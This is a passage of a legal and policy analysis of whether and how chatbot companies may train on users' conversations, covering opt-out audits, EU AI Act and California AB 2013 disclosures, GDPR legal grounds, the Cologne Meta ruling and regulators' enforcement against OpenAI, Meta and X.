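The user cannot settle these questions by asking the chatbot. If it gave a stranger the sibling's name and diagnosis, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on the letter, but if it did not, that would prove little. Even the strong membership tests that Hayes and colleagues ran were unreliable for any single text.

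A more practical test would use invented users. An auditor could open two groups of accounts, opt one group out of training, and put distinctive phrases into the conversations of both. The auditor would later search the training data for those phrases, without reading any real person's chats. The company would have to give the auditor access to the data and must not know which accounts were part of the test.

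The test has to be large because companies train on only a sample of conversations. Suppose a company trains on one in 1,000 conversations and ignores opt-outs. The chance that none of 1,000 test conversations from opted-out accounts appears in the training data is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so finding none would mean little. With 10,000 test conversations, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Test conversations from accounts that had not opted out would show whether the search worked and what share of conversations the company used. No chatbot company appears to have published such a test.

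Checks are most useful before training begins. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority warned Meta's users that an objection applies only to future training.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which the Commission describes as a minimal baseline.

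The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources that companies must report in their training data summaries, alongside public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages and artificial data. Companies must also say whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other services, and describe those services in general terms. If a company continues to train a model after release, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

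Someone could therefore learn that a company trained on its users' chats. But the form does not require the company to report the number of people whose conversations it used, the number who opted out, or the error rate of its filters. The Commission says it asks for different levels of detail on different sources to protect trade secrets.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites, but sets no format for it. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists some of the required subjects, including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2013*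 (2024), noted that Californians could not tell which data companies used to train which products, including when they gave these products sensitive personal information.

OpenAI and Anthropic published general descriptions of their training data. According to PYMNTS, neither named a specific dataset, and both listed user-provided data, subject to opt-outs, as one broad category. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that both companies said their training data may contain personal information. That answer does not help someone concerned about their chats, because the web contains so much personal information that a company would have to give the same answer even if it had never trained on users' chats.

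Elon Musk's xAI sued to block enforcement of the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, and several other large developers had published nothing under the law by early 2026, according to the *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a voluntary form of scrutiny that scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Public scores can press companies to publish more, but they measure disclosure, not accuracy. A company could earn a point for describing its filter even if the filter worked badly.

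### Access requests, courts and regulators

The GDPR gives people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them. Three hundred people used this right to get their ChatGPT histories, which they gave to Karnam and colleagues. In describing the files, the researchers mention no record of which conversations OpenAI had used for training or shown to reviewers.

A more specific written request might produce more information. However, disconnecting conversations from accounts protects users' identities from reviewers, and it may also leave a company unable to tell a person whether their chats are in its training data.

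In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments, one person who wanted to keep their messages out of training complained that the platform had asked for screenshots showing that its AI had their personal information. Another said that their privacy settings changed back after every major update. These individual complaints do not show how often either problem occurs. The second person could see that the settings had changed, but could not have seen whether the company was ignoring a setting that stayed off.

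Courts can order a company to reveal far more, as they did when the publishers suing OpenAI asked for millions of conversations. Few users could afford such a lawsuit, and in this one users had to accept other people's lawyers reading their conversations.

Regulators can investigate without publishing private material. In May 2025 the DPC told Meta to report by October on how well its safeguards for AI training were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). A company's report on itself is weaker evidence than an inspection of its systems, but the company must submit it to an authority that can ask further questions.

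Technical checks could reduce the need to trust anyone's report. A chatbot company could keep a public log of the programs allowed to process conversations, as Google does for its keyboard models. The log could show that only a program that checks the opt-out setting can pass conversations on for training. The company would still need to show that other programs could not read another copy of the conversations.

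### The companies' reasons for saying little

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed list of training data could help a competitor build a similar model, and the Commission accepted this concern when it designed its form. AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* suggests that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets might count as taking property under the US Constitution.

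This argument is much stronger for the names and proportions of datasets than for basic facts about users' privacy. A competitor would gain little from knowing, for example, that 12% of users had opted out or that reviewers had read one conversation in 5,000. OpenAI has already published error rates for the public version of its Privacy Filter, including poor results on some kinds of identifier.

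Security is a good reason to keep abuse filters secret, since people seeking weapon instructions could use the details to avoid detection. It is a weaker reason to keep secret how filters remove names and addresses, because most users want those filters to work. Publishing their exact weaknesses might still help an attacker learn which kinds of personal detail are likely to remain in a stolen dataset, so a company could give that information to an auditor and publish only the overall results.

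ChatGPT handles billions of messages a day, so OpenAI could not answer individual users by investigating each message by hand. A searchable record of every conversation's path into training would be another sensitive store that hackers could steal and courts could demand. But a company could use a few thousand invented conversations to test whether its system generally respects opt-outs, without keeping such a record for everyone.

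Vague wording also benefits the companies. A company that says it "may" use conversations for training can start, stop or expand the practice without changing its policy or breaking a promise. If it published a precise figure, users or regulators could hold it to that figure, and it might have to explain any change.

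## When European law allows training on users' data

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data, and saying in a privacy policy that it may train on conversations does not provide one. Article 6 lists six grounds, of which consent, contract and legitimate interest could plausibly cover training a chatbot. If the training data includes special category data, such as the diagnosis in the genetics clinic's letter, the company also needs an exception under Article 9.

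### Consent, contract and legitimate interest

Consent is the hardest legal ground for a company to use. People can withdraw it at any time, and they must give it through a clear act of their own, so a setting that is already switched on does not count. OpenAI's default setting and the switch in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, which was already on, would therefore not easily qualify.

A company can rely on its contract with a user only for what it must do with the user's data to provide the service it promised, and EU judges read this narrowly. On 9 December 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled on Meta's targeted advertising. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the judges found that personalised advertisements were not "objectively indispensable" to Facebook or Instagram.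 Chatbot companies would have the same difficulty using contracts to justify training. OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions for people who have refused training, so they could hardly argue that the answers depend on training with users' data.

That leaves legitimate interest, which Meta uses for its AI training in the EU. A company relying on this ground does not have to ask permission, but people have a right to object, and the company must carry out and document a three-step test. The EDPB explained how to apply the test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested because national authorities had no common position. The EDPB says the GDPR does not rank the legal grounds, so a company may choose legitimate interest even where it could ask for consent.

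### The three-step test and the hospital letter

The company must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. A chatbot company can do this easily, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. "Improving our services" would be a weaker description, because the EDPB expects companies to explain what kind of model they are building and what it should be able to do.

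The company must then show that the training is necessary, meaning that it would serve the interest and that a less intrusive method would not be enough. Whether training on the letter is necessary depends on which details the company uses. It can learn how people ask about medical letters, and whether the chatbot explained one well, without the sibling's name or date of birth. It could mask those details, use invented letters or ask for volunteers.

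It is less clear how good an alternative has to be. The EDPB refers to methods that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But it also quotes a 2008 opinion on a German register of foreign residents, in which Miguel Poiares Maduro, advising the Court of Justice as an advocate general, thought it enough for an alternative to "perform adequately". By that standard, Anthropic's history counts against training by default, because the company offered Claude for more than two years without training on ordinary chats unless users had agreed. If the alternative must be equally effective, a company can argue that training on real conversations produces a better chatbot, which outsiders cannot easily test.

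In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The letter contains health and genetic data, and the user sent it to get an answer. A contractor might read it, although a stranger is very unlikely to extract it from the finished model. In the company's favor, a better chatbot helps many people, including the user, and the EDPB allows the company to count these benefits.

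Much also depends on what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, describing the training in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it. Grosse and Ebert surveyed British chatbot users in 2024, and more than half did not know that companies could train on what they typed. The sibling would not know that the letter had gone into a chatbot.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a similar argument in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The case began when Germany's competition authority challenged Meta's collection of data from many sources. The court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it, particularly if they were children.

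The General Court took a similar line in its December 2026 judgment on advertising. It rejected Meta's claim of legitimate interest because the company had not shown that less intrusive means would fail, and because users could not have expected such advertising without their consent. The judgment does not settle the question for chatbots, since Meta used the data to target the same people it came from, while training pools everyone's data to build a general product. It does show that the company bears the burden of proof. Meta can still appeal on points of law.

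The company would probably fail the test if it trained on the letter as the user pasted it, because it does not need the sibling's name and the sibling could not expect this use. It would have a reasonable case if it first removed the identifying details. But a company makes one assessment for a very large number of conversations, knowing that some contain letters like this, so the outcome depends heavily on its safeguards.

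The EDPB lists measures that could tip the balance towards the company. The table applies the main ones to the letter.

| Safeguard | Effect for the person who pasted the letter | Effect for the sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Masking identifying details or replacing them with invented ones | Hides names and contact details, but the illness and the family tie remain | The same, and more important because the sibling's name is in the text |
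| Waiting between collecting the data and training on it | Gives time to opt out or delete the chat | None, unless somebody tells the sibling |
| Offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts | Keeps the letter out if the user acts | None, because the setting belongs to the user |
| Erasing data on request even when the GDPR does not require it | Removes stored copies that the company can still find | Possible if the sibling knows about the letter and can help the company find it |
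| Letting people report that a model has repeated personal data | Useful only after a leak | The same |
| Publicising the training through emails, media campaigns or labels | May make the user aware of the training | May reveal that chatbots train on chats, but not that this letter is among them |

Only measures that go beyond a company's existing duties count in the balancing test. If a company must mask names to pass the necessity step, it cannot count the masking again here. This matters for the sibling because masking is the only measure in the table that protects someone who knows nothing about the letter. The tests of OpenAI's Privacy Filter also showed how much masking can miss.

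### Special category data and people who are only mentioned

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, some medical and research purposes, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interest is not an exception, so a company that passes the three-step test may still be breaking the law.

Meta has invoked the exception for public data to defend training on social media posts. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that this exception applies only if the person intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. Someone who types a diagnosis into a private chat has no such intention. The exception might not even cover some of the shared ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google's results in 2025, because the users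 had misunderstood the checkbox. It cannot apply to the sibling's diagnosis, because somebody else disclosed it.

Explicit consent could cover what users say about their own health, but users cannot consent for anyone else. The EDPB distinguishes between data that a company collects from the person concerned and data that it gets from another source. The letter contains both kinds. The sibling has no relationship with the company, has not seen its notices and has no account in which to change a setting.

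The definition of special category data is also wide. In a 2024 case about selling pharmacy-only medicines online, the Court of Justice held that information is health data if someone could deduce a person's state of health from it. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. A false note in a chatbot's memory that a user has a persistent cough would therefore count as health data.

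In the same judgment, the Court of Justice held that, unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing any part of a dataset that mixes sensitive and ordinary data if the company collects it as a whole and cannot separate the items at the time of collection. This holds even if only one item is sensitive. If only one conversation in 100 contains sensitive data, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. In practice, every large set of chats will therefore fall under the rule.

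A company might answer that it can separate them. Anthropic sorted hundreds of thousands of conversations by topic for its study of personal guidance, so it could presumably also leave health conversations out of its training data. But sorting software makes mistakes, and the court referred to separation at the time of collection, not afterwards. Taken literally, the prohibition would also cover ordinary use of a chatbot, because the sibling has not agreed to the company storing the letter or producing an answer about it either. Companies cite such consequences as a reason to read Article 9 less strictly, while their opponents say the text does not permit this.

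### Using a question for another purpose

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires companies to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a company collected the letter only to answer a question, it would have to consider whether training was compatible with that purpose.

Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider: how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, whether the data is sensitive, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Most of these count against training on the letter. Explaining a letter to one person has little connection with building a product for everyone, the user wrote in private, and the data is genetic. The company could point to de-identification and the small chance that the model would repeat the letter.

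However, a company can largely avoid this question by announcing both purposes at the start. If OpenAI tells people when they sign up that it will use their chats for training, training is one of the original purposes, and the remaining issue is whether OpenAI has a legal ground for it. Purpose limitation therefore matters most when a company changes its plans. In 2025 Anthropic applied its new training terms only to new chats and old ones that users resumed, which fits the rule well. A company that began training on years of stored conversations would be in a weaker position.

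Opinion 28/2024 leaves it to national authorities to assess compatibility. When discussing what people expect from a chatbot already in use, the EDPB makes a related distinction between using a person's data to adapt the service to them and using it to change the service for all customers. People who want ChatGPT to remember their allergies have not necessarily accepted the use of their medical history to improve it for everyone.

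### What people can demand, before and after training

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data from people must tell them at the time why it wants the data, which legal ground it relies on, and who will receive the data. If the data comes from someone else, the company must normally inform the person concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB, discussing data copied from public websites, says companies may use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions. An AI company could plausibly rely on it here, because the letter gives the sibling's name and date of birth but perhaps no address, and the company would have to investigate the sibling to send a notice. The right to information may therefore not protect the sibling, even before training begins.

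The right of access works well for a chat history but poorly for a training set. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that no longer needs to identify people for its purpose does not have to keep identifying details just to answer requests. A company that has cut the link between its training data and users' accounts can therefore often decline access requests. Users can supply extra information to help the company find their data. For example, a user who kept a letter they had entered into the tool could send its text and ask the company to search its training files, but nobody can search a model's weights this way.

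People also have a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about false information ChatGPT had given about an individual. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI did not correct the information or answer a request to know what data it had processed. A company can filter out a wrong answer, but that does not correct whatever in the model produced it.

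When a company relies on legitimate interest, people can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the objector's interests. An objection made before training can keep a conversation out of training altogether, while a later one affects only future training. Meta told a German court in May 2025 that it would leave data covered by later objections out of subsequent training, so that the information would fade from the model. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models forgot texts from early in training, which gives Meta's claim some support, though not for copies of its models that other people have already downloaded.

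People can have their data erased when, for example, the company no longer needs it, they have successfully objected to its use, or the processing was unlawful. Deleting data from logs and training files is straightforward, but removing it from a trained model is rarely practical. The EDPB says authorities may order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Authorities must consider whether such an order is proportionate, given the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation and the cost of complying. They are therefore unlikely to make a company destroy a model because of a single request.

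### Whether a trained model is itself personal data

How far these rights apply to a model depends on whether it contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) concludes that large language models do not contain it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), which calls the finding controversial, the paper reasons that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". Storing a model would then not count as processing personal data. People could still demand information, correction or deletion for the inputs and outputs of the surrounding system, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains.

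This position is practical because it applies people's rights to the chat logs and answers, where a company can act on them. It fits the evidence on memorisation less well, since researchers have extracted names, contact details and almost a whole novel from trained models.

The EDPB took a different view five months later. It said that information can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to provide it. Under its test for anonymity, the likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A chatbot company would therefore have to consider the author of a single letter as well as the heavy user whose email address appears in hundreds of chats. The opinion sets no numerical limit for what counts as insignificant.

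To judge a claim that a model is anonymous, authorities can examine how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against extraction and membership inference. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also expects tougher testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. If the company's documents do not convince the authority, the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate GDPR compliance.

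Other specialists take positions between these two. The Swiss law firm Vischer argues in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the state's data protection authority warned in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data stored as numbers, and that providers must check whether others could receive personal data in the output. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, held a public consultation in the summer of 2025, which it announced in *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. The EDPB's opinion carries the most weight because it is meant to guide all the national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it.

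Whether a model contains personal data has large consequences if its training was unlawful. Suppose a company trained a chatbot on patients' messages without a valid legal ground. If the model still contains personal data, an order to delete that data could prevent the company from using the model. A hospital that bought the model would also have to check how the company had trained it, and more thoroughly if the risks to patients were high. But if the company could prove that the model was anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it, and in the EDPB's view the unlawful training would not affect its later use. This gives companies a strong reason to claim anonymity. National law may be stricter. For example, Italy's data protection code says that nobody may use data processed in breach of the rules.

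### EDPS v SRB and the duty to inform

A court case about a failed Spanish bank clarified when coded data is personal, and for whom. After the rescue of Banco Popular in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told them it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The General Court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

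The Court of Justice held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, and that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when their data is collected, and judges must assess it from the viewpoint of the organisation collecting the data, so it made no difference whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify the people who expressed the opinions. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, according to the European law journal eucrim. The judges were applying the regulation for EU institutions, which is closely modelled on the GDPR, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

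Constantin applies the ruling to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected the chats, even if no contractor can tell who wrote them. This conclusion is convincing, and it means a company cannot avoid the duty by removing usernames before it passes conversations on. It does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule, because the GDPR lets a company describe recipients by category. OpenAI might have complied if its notice mentioned outside service providers, even without saying that people would read the chats.

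The ruling could also help companies that use someone else's model. If identifiability depends on who holds the data, a model might contain personal data for the developer, which still has the training set, but not for a small firm that downloads the weights. The Court of Justice did not consider AI models, so this is only a possible extension of the ruling. It would not help with the genetics letter, because a contractor who reads the sibling's full name can identify them without a key.

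### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In the best-known court ruling on AI training under the GDPR, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to issue an urgent order stopping Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia requested the order in May 2025, and the court ruled on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. The association did not try to stop Meta from using conversations with Meta AI, and argued that Meta could manage with those alone. The decision is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

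The judges applied the three-step test. They accepted Meta's interest in offering an assistant adapted to regional customs. On necessity, they found no reliable alternative that would work equally well, and they did not require Meta to justify each item of data, as Moos (2025) points out in a lecture on the case. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its account was more likely than not to be true.

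In balancing the interests, the judges relied heavily on the fact that anyone could already see the posts and find them through search engines. They found that people should have expected AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the date Meta had originally planned to begin. For older posts, it was enough that Meta had notified users and given them about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The judges conceded that these options did not protect people who appear in someone else's posts, but they considered the interference with those people's rights fairly small, partly because a model is unlikely to reproduce information that appears only once. They also gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI.

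Their treatment of Article 9, which prohibits processing special category data, was bolder. They agreed that the training data would contain such data, that the exception for public data covered only what users had posted about themselves, and that the Court of Justice had applied the prohibition to mixed datasets. They still held that the prohibition did not block the training, reasoning that when a company does not seek out sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only after the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. They based this on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the Court of Justice held that an operator must check links to sensitive data after a request. A literal reading, they argued, would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, and the AI Act's legislators cannot have wanted that.

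There are good reasons to agree with the consumer association that Article 9 prohibited the training, although the law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the dismissal convincing. A search engine can remove a link as soon as someone complains, but the judges acknowledged that Meta cannot readily remove a photograph's influence from a trained model. People also cannot ask for the removal of posts they don't know about. The Court of Justice had already rejected the idea that the prohibition depends on whether a company is looking for sensitive information.

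The AI Act can support either side. It contains an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect bias. The Cologne judges inferred from this that the legislators knew about the GDPR's limits and saw no need for a rule on accidental processing. One could equally conclude that the legislators would have written an exception for accidental processing if they had wanted one, especially as the AI Act, by its own terms, leaves the GDPR unaffected. Article 88c, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would add a rule on AI to the GDPR but is not yet law. The judges could not refer the question to the Court of Justice in urgent proceedings, and said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider doing so.

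The ruling gives much weaker support for training on private conversations. The judges regarded the interference as small mainly because other people could already read the data, which is not true of private chats. A company also could not rely on the exception for public data, even for what users say about themselves. Advance notice and an easy way to object would still count in the company's favour.

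Shortly before the Cologne judgment, Hamburg's authority had opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). At the Cologne hearing, the authority largely accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, though it thought users could have expected the training only from 27 May 2025. It also distinguished between improving an existing service and building a separate AI model that anyone can use. After the judgment it dropped its proceedings, Moos reports. On 12 August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig refused an urgent order in a parallel case because it saw no urgency, leaving open whether the training was lawful.

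## Enforcement in Europe and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to one national regulator, its lead authority. For many of the largest technology companies, this is Ireland's DPC. Hamburg's data protection authority was not Meta's lead authority, so in 2025 it could threaten the company only with a temporary measure.

### One regulator for each company

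The lead authority is the regulator of the country where the company has its main EU office. The main office is normally the one that runs the company's European administration, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data. Meta, Google and OpenAI have their main EU offices in Ireland.

Someone in Portugal who thinks OpenAI has misused their conversations can complain to the Portuguese authority, which involves the DPC because the case concerns several countries. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the DPC rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

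This system spares companies from conflicting rulings in 27 countries, but it makes everyone in the EU depend on the pace and priorities of one authority. The other authorities have some influence. The DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Other authorities objected, the EDPB intervened, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

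In urgent cases, any authority can act alone in its own country for up to three months, the power Hamburg meant to use against Meta. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so any national regulator can act against it directly. Italy's authority, the Garante, did this in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek had told the Garante that European law did not apply. The same year, the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for using people's data without a valid legal ground.

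### Italy's case against OpenAI

OpenAI also had no EU office when the Garante first acted against it. On 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI told people too little, had no legal ground for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

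The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give users and non-users a way to object to training, and base the training on consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with users. The order lasted four weeks, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with new notices and an objection form.

The investigation continued until December 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, had not been open enough about it, had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, and had no proper age checks. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

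By that time OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which became the controller for its European users in February 2024. The Garante itself ruled on the earlier conduct, but sent the DPC its file so that the DPC could pursue any continuing violations. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because the DPC had become the competent authority. The result fits the EDPB's 2019 view that responsibility for a case can move with a company's main office until a regulator makes its final decision.

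The court annulled the €15 million fine without deciding whether OpenAI's training was lawful, whether the company had told people enough, or whether it should have reported the breach to the Garante. The annulment therefore does not show that OpenAI complied with the GDPR. Some later articles still cite the fine as if it stood.

The case shows a weakness in the lead authority system. A company under investigation can end up with a different regulator by opening an office in another country, although it has to show that the office really makes the decisions. The move does not make earlier conduct lawful, and the DPC can still examine that conduct. But after three years of work by the Italian authority, there is still no valid ruling on how OpenAI trained the first public version of ChatGPT.

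### How the DPC negotiates

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to deal with AI products before companies release them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, its September 2026 report on its work from 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss a planned product with a specialist unit before they start processing people's data. The unit looks for serious risks and recommends changes. The DPC keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries, which can end in fines.

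The DPC records a significant rise in such discussions about AI, which it attributes partly to the rapid development of generative AI. It charts them by year and type of technology, and ranks the data protection problems its recommendations raise most often. These statistics describe the DPC's workload. Judging whether the method works would also require knowing how many recommendations the companies followed and how the products changed.

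A few cases are public. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, because the DPC had not received the information it wanted about privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, with clearer explanations and more controls for users. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the DPC's request. It went ahead a year later, after making its objection form easier to use, lengthening the notice period and improving its filtering of personal details.

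The Cologne judges later cited the notice period and the chance to object as reasons for letting Meta's training proceed. The changes the DPC negotiated therefore protected people who used the objection form and also strengthened Meta's legal defence against claims by anyone else.

### Training on private messages

An AI agent connected to someone's email or messaging account can also read what other people have written to them. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several companies had originally planned to train their models on data that such tools extracted from private message services (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). After what it calls extensive engagement, the DPC obtained clear commitments that the companies would not do so.

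The DPC says that such training breaches the GDPR and calls it "a serious intrusion into the private space" of everyone involved, whether or not they use the tools. It does not make this conclusion depend on the company's safeguards, although regulators usually do when they discuss legitimate interest.

The DPC was less definite about special category data. It said companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which only restates the law. Several companies have also made commitments on this, but the talks continue. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of training, but this does not help those whose messages are in someone else's inbox.

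The DPC did not name the companies or say how many there were. It did not publish the commitments, so outsiders cannot tell when they begin, whether they expire, whether they apply outside Europe, or whether any company had already trained on private messages. The DPC says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and will take further action where necessary, but it does not explain how it will check compliance.

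The scope of the promise is also unclear. Suppose the sibling in the genetics example emails their diagnosis to a relative, whose AI agent reads the email. If one of these companies provides the agent, it should not train on the email. It is less certain whether the promise covers a summary of the email that the agent writes in a chat, or a note that the agent saves in its memory. If the relative pastes the email into an ordinary chatbot, the company may treat it as part of the chat, to which its normal training terms apply.

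### The Grok case

In August 2024, the DPC also took Elon Musk's social network X to Ireland's High Court. Users had noticed in July that a setting, switched on by default, allowed the company to train its chatbot Grok on their public posts. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and in September it made that undertaking permanent. The DPC then ended the case.

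The undertaking covered less than three months of posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a wider, formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. In February 2026 it opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. The DPC's December 2026 statement on AI agents did not cover either inquiry.

### Negotiation compared with fines

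Negotiation has a great advantage for AI training because it lets regulators act before the training starts. A regulator can order a company to delete a database years after it was unlawfully compiled, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's messages from a trained model. Stopping the training beforehand protects people better than punishing the company later. It also protects those who would never have complained because they did not know their messages were involved.

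Secrecy is the main drawback. When a regulator makes a formal decision, it has to give reasons, which other authorities can criticise and judges can review. The DPC has declared training on private messages unlawful without publishing its reasoning. A company that thinks the DPC is wrong has no decision to appeal, and neither does a user who thinks the commitments are too weak. Companies outside the talks learn the conclusion, but not which safeguards, if any, would have changed it.

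Companies have a reason to listen to the DPC in voluntary talks because it can open an inquiry, impose a fine or go to court, as it did against X in 2024. If the DPC rarely used these powers, its requests would carry less weight.

Fines have a poor record so far in this field. The Garante announced its €15 million fine against OpenAI 21 months after it had blocked ChatGPT, and 15 months later the fine no longer stood. The fine also came long after OpenAI had trained the models concerned. Fines may still deter other companies, but that amount would probably not have deterred a company of OpenAI's size.

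Quick orders and court applications were the most effective measures in these cases. The Garante's 2023 order led to an objection form within a month, and the DPC's 2024 court application stopped X from using the disputed posts within days. Negotiation probably works best when the regulator can threaten such measures. The DPC could reduce the secrecy by publishing who has made which commitment and from what date, since a promise not to do something reveals few trade secrets.

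### The Digital Omnibus

The authorities still apply the existing GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act is already law. Before the data protection part can become law, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must each settle a position on it and then negotiate a common text.

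Two of the Commission's amendments concern AI training directly. Article 88c would state in the GDPR that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission attached conditions, such as limiting the data used, informing people better and giving them an unconditional right to object. Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data that ends up in AI training. A company would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

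The Commission presented the two amendments as clarifications. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, recorded the Commission's assurance that the proposal was "not intended to weaken protections". Supporters wanted more than clarification. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the American law and economics blog Truth on the Market, recommended both amendments and complained that European regulators resist any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data.

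### How the AI clause disappeared and came back

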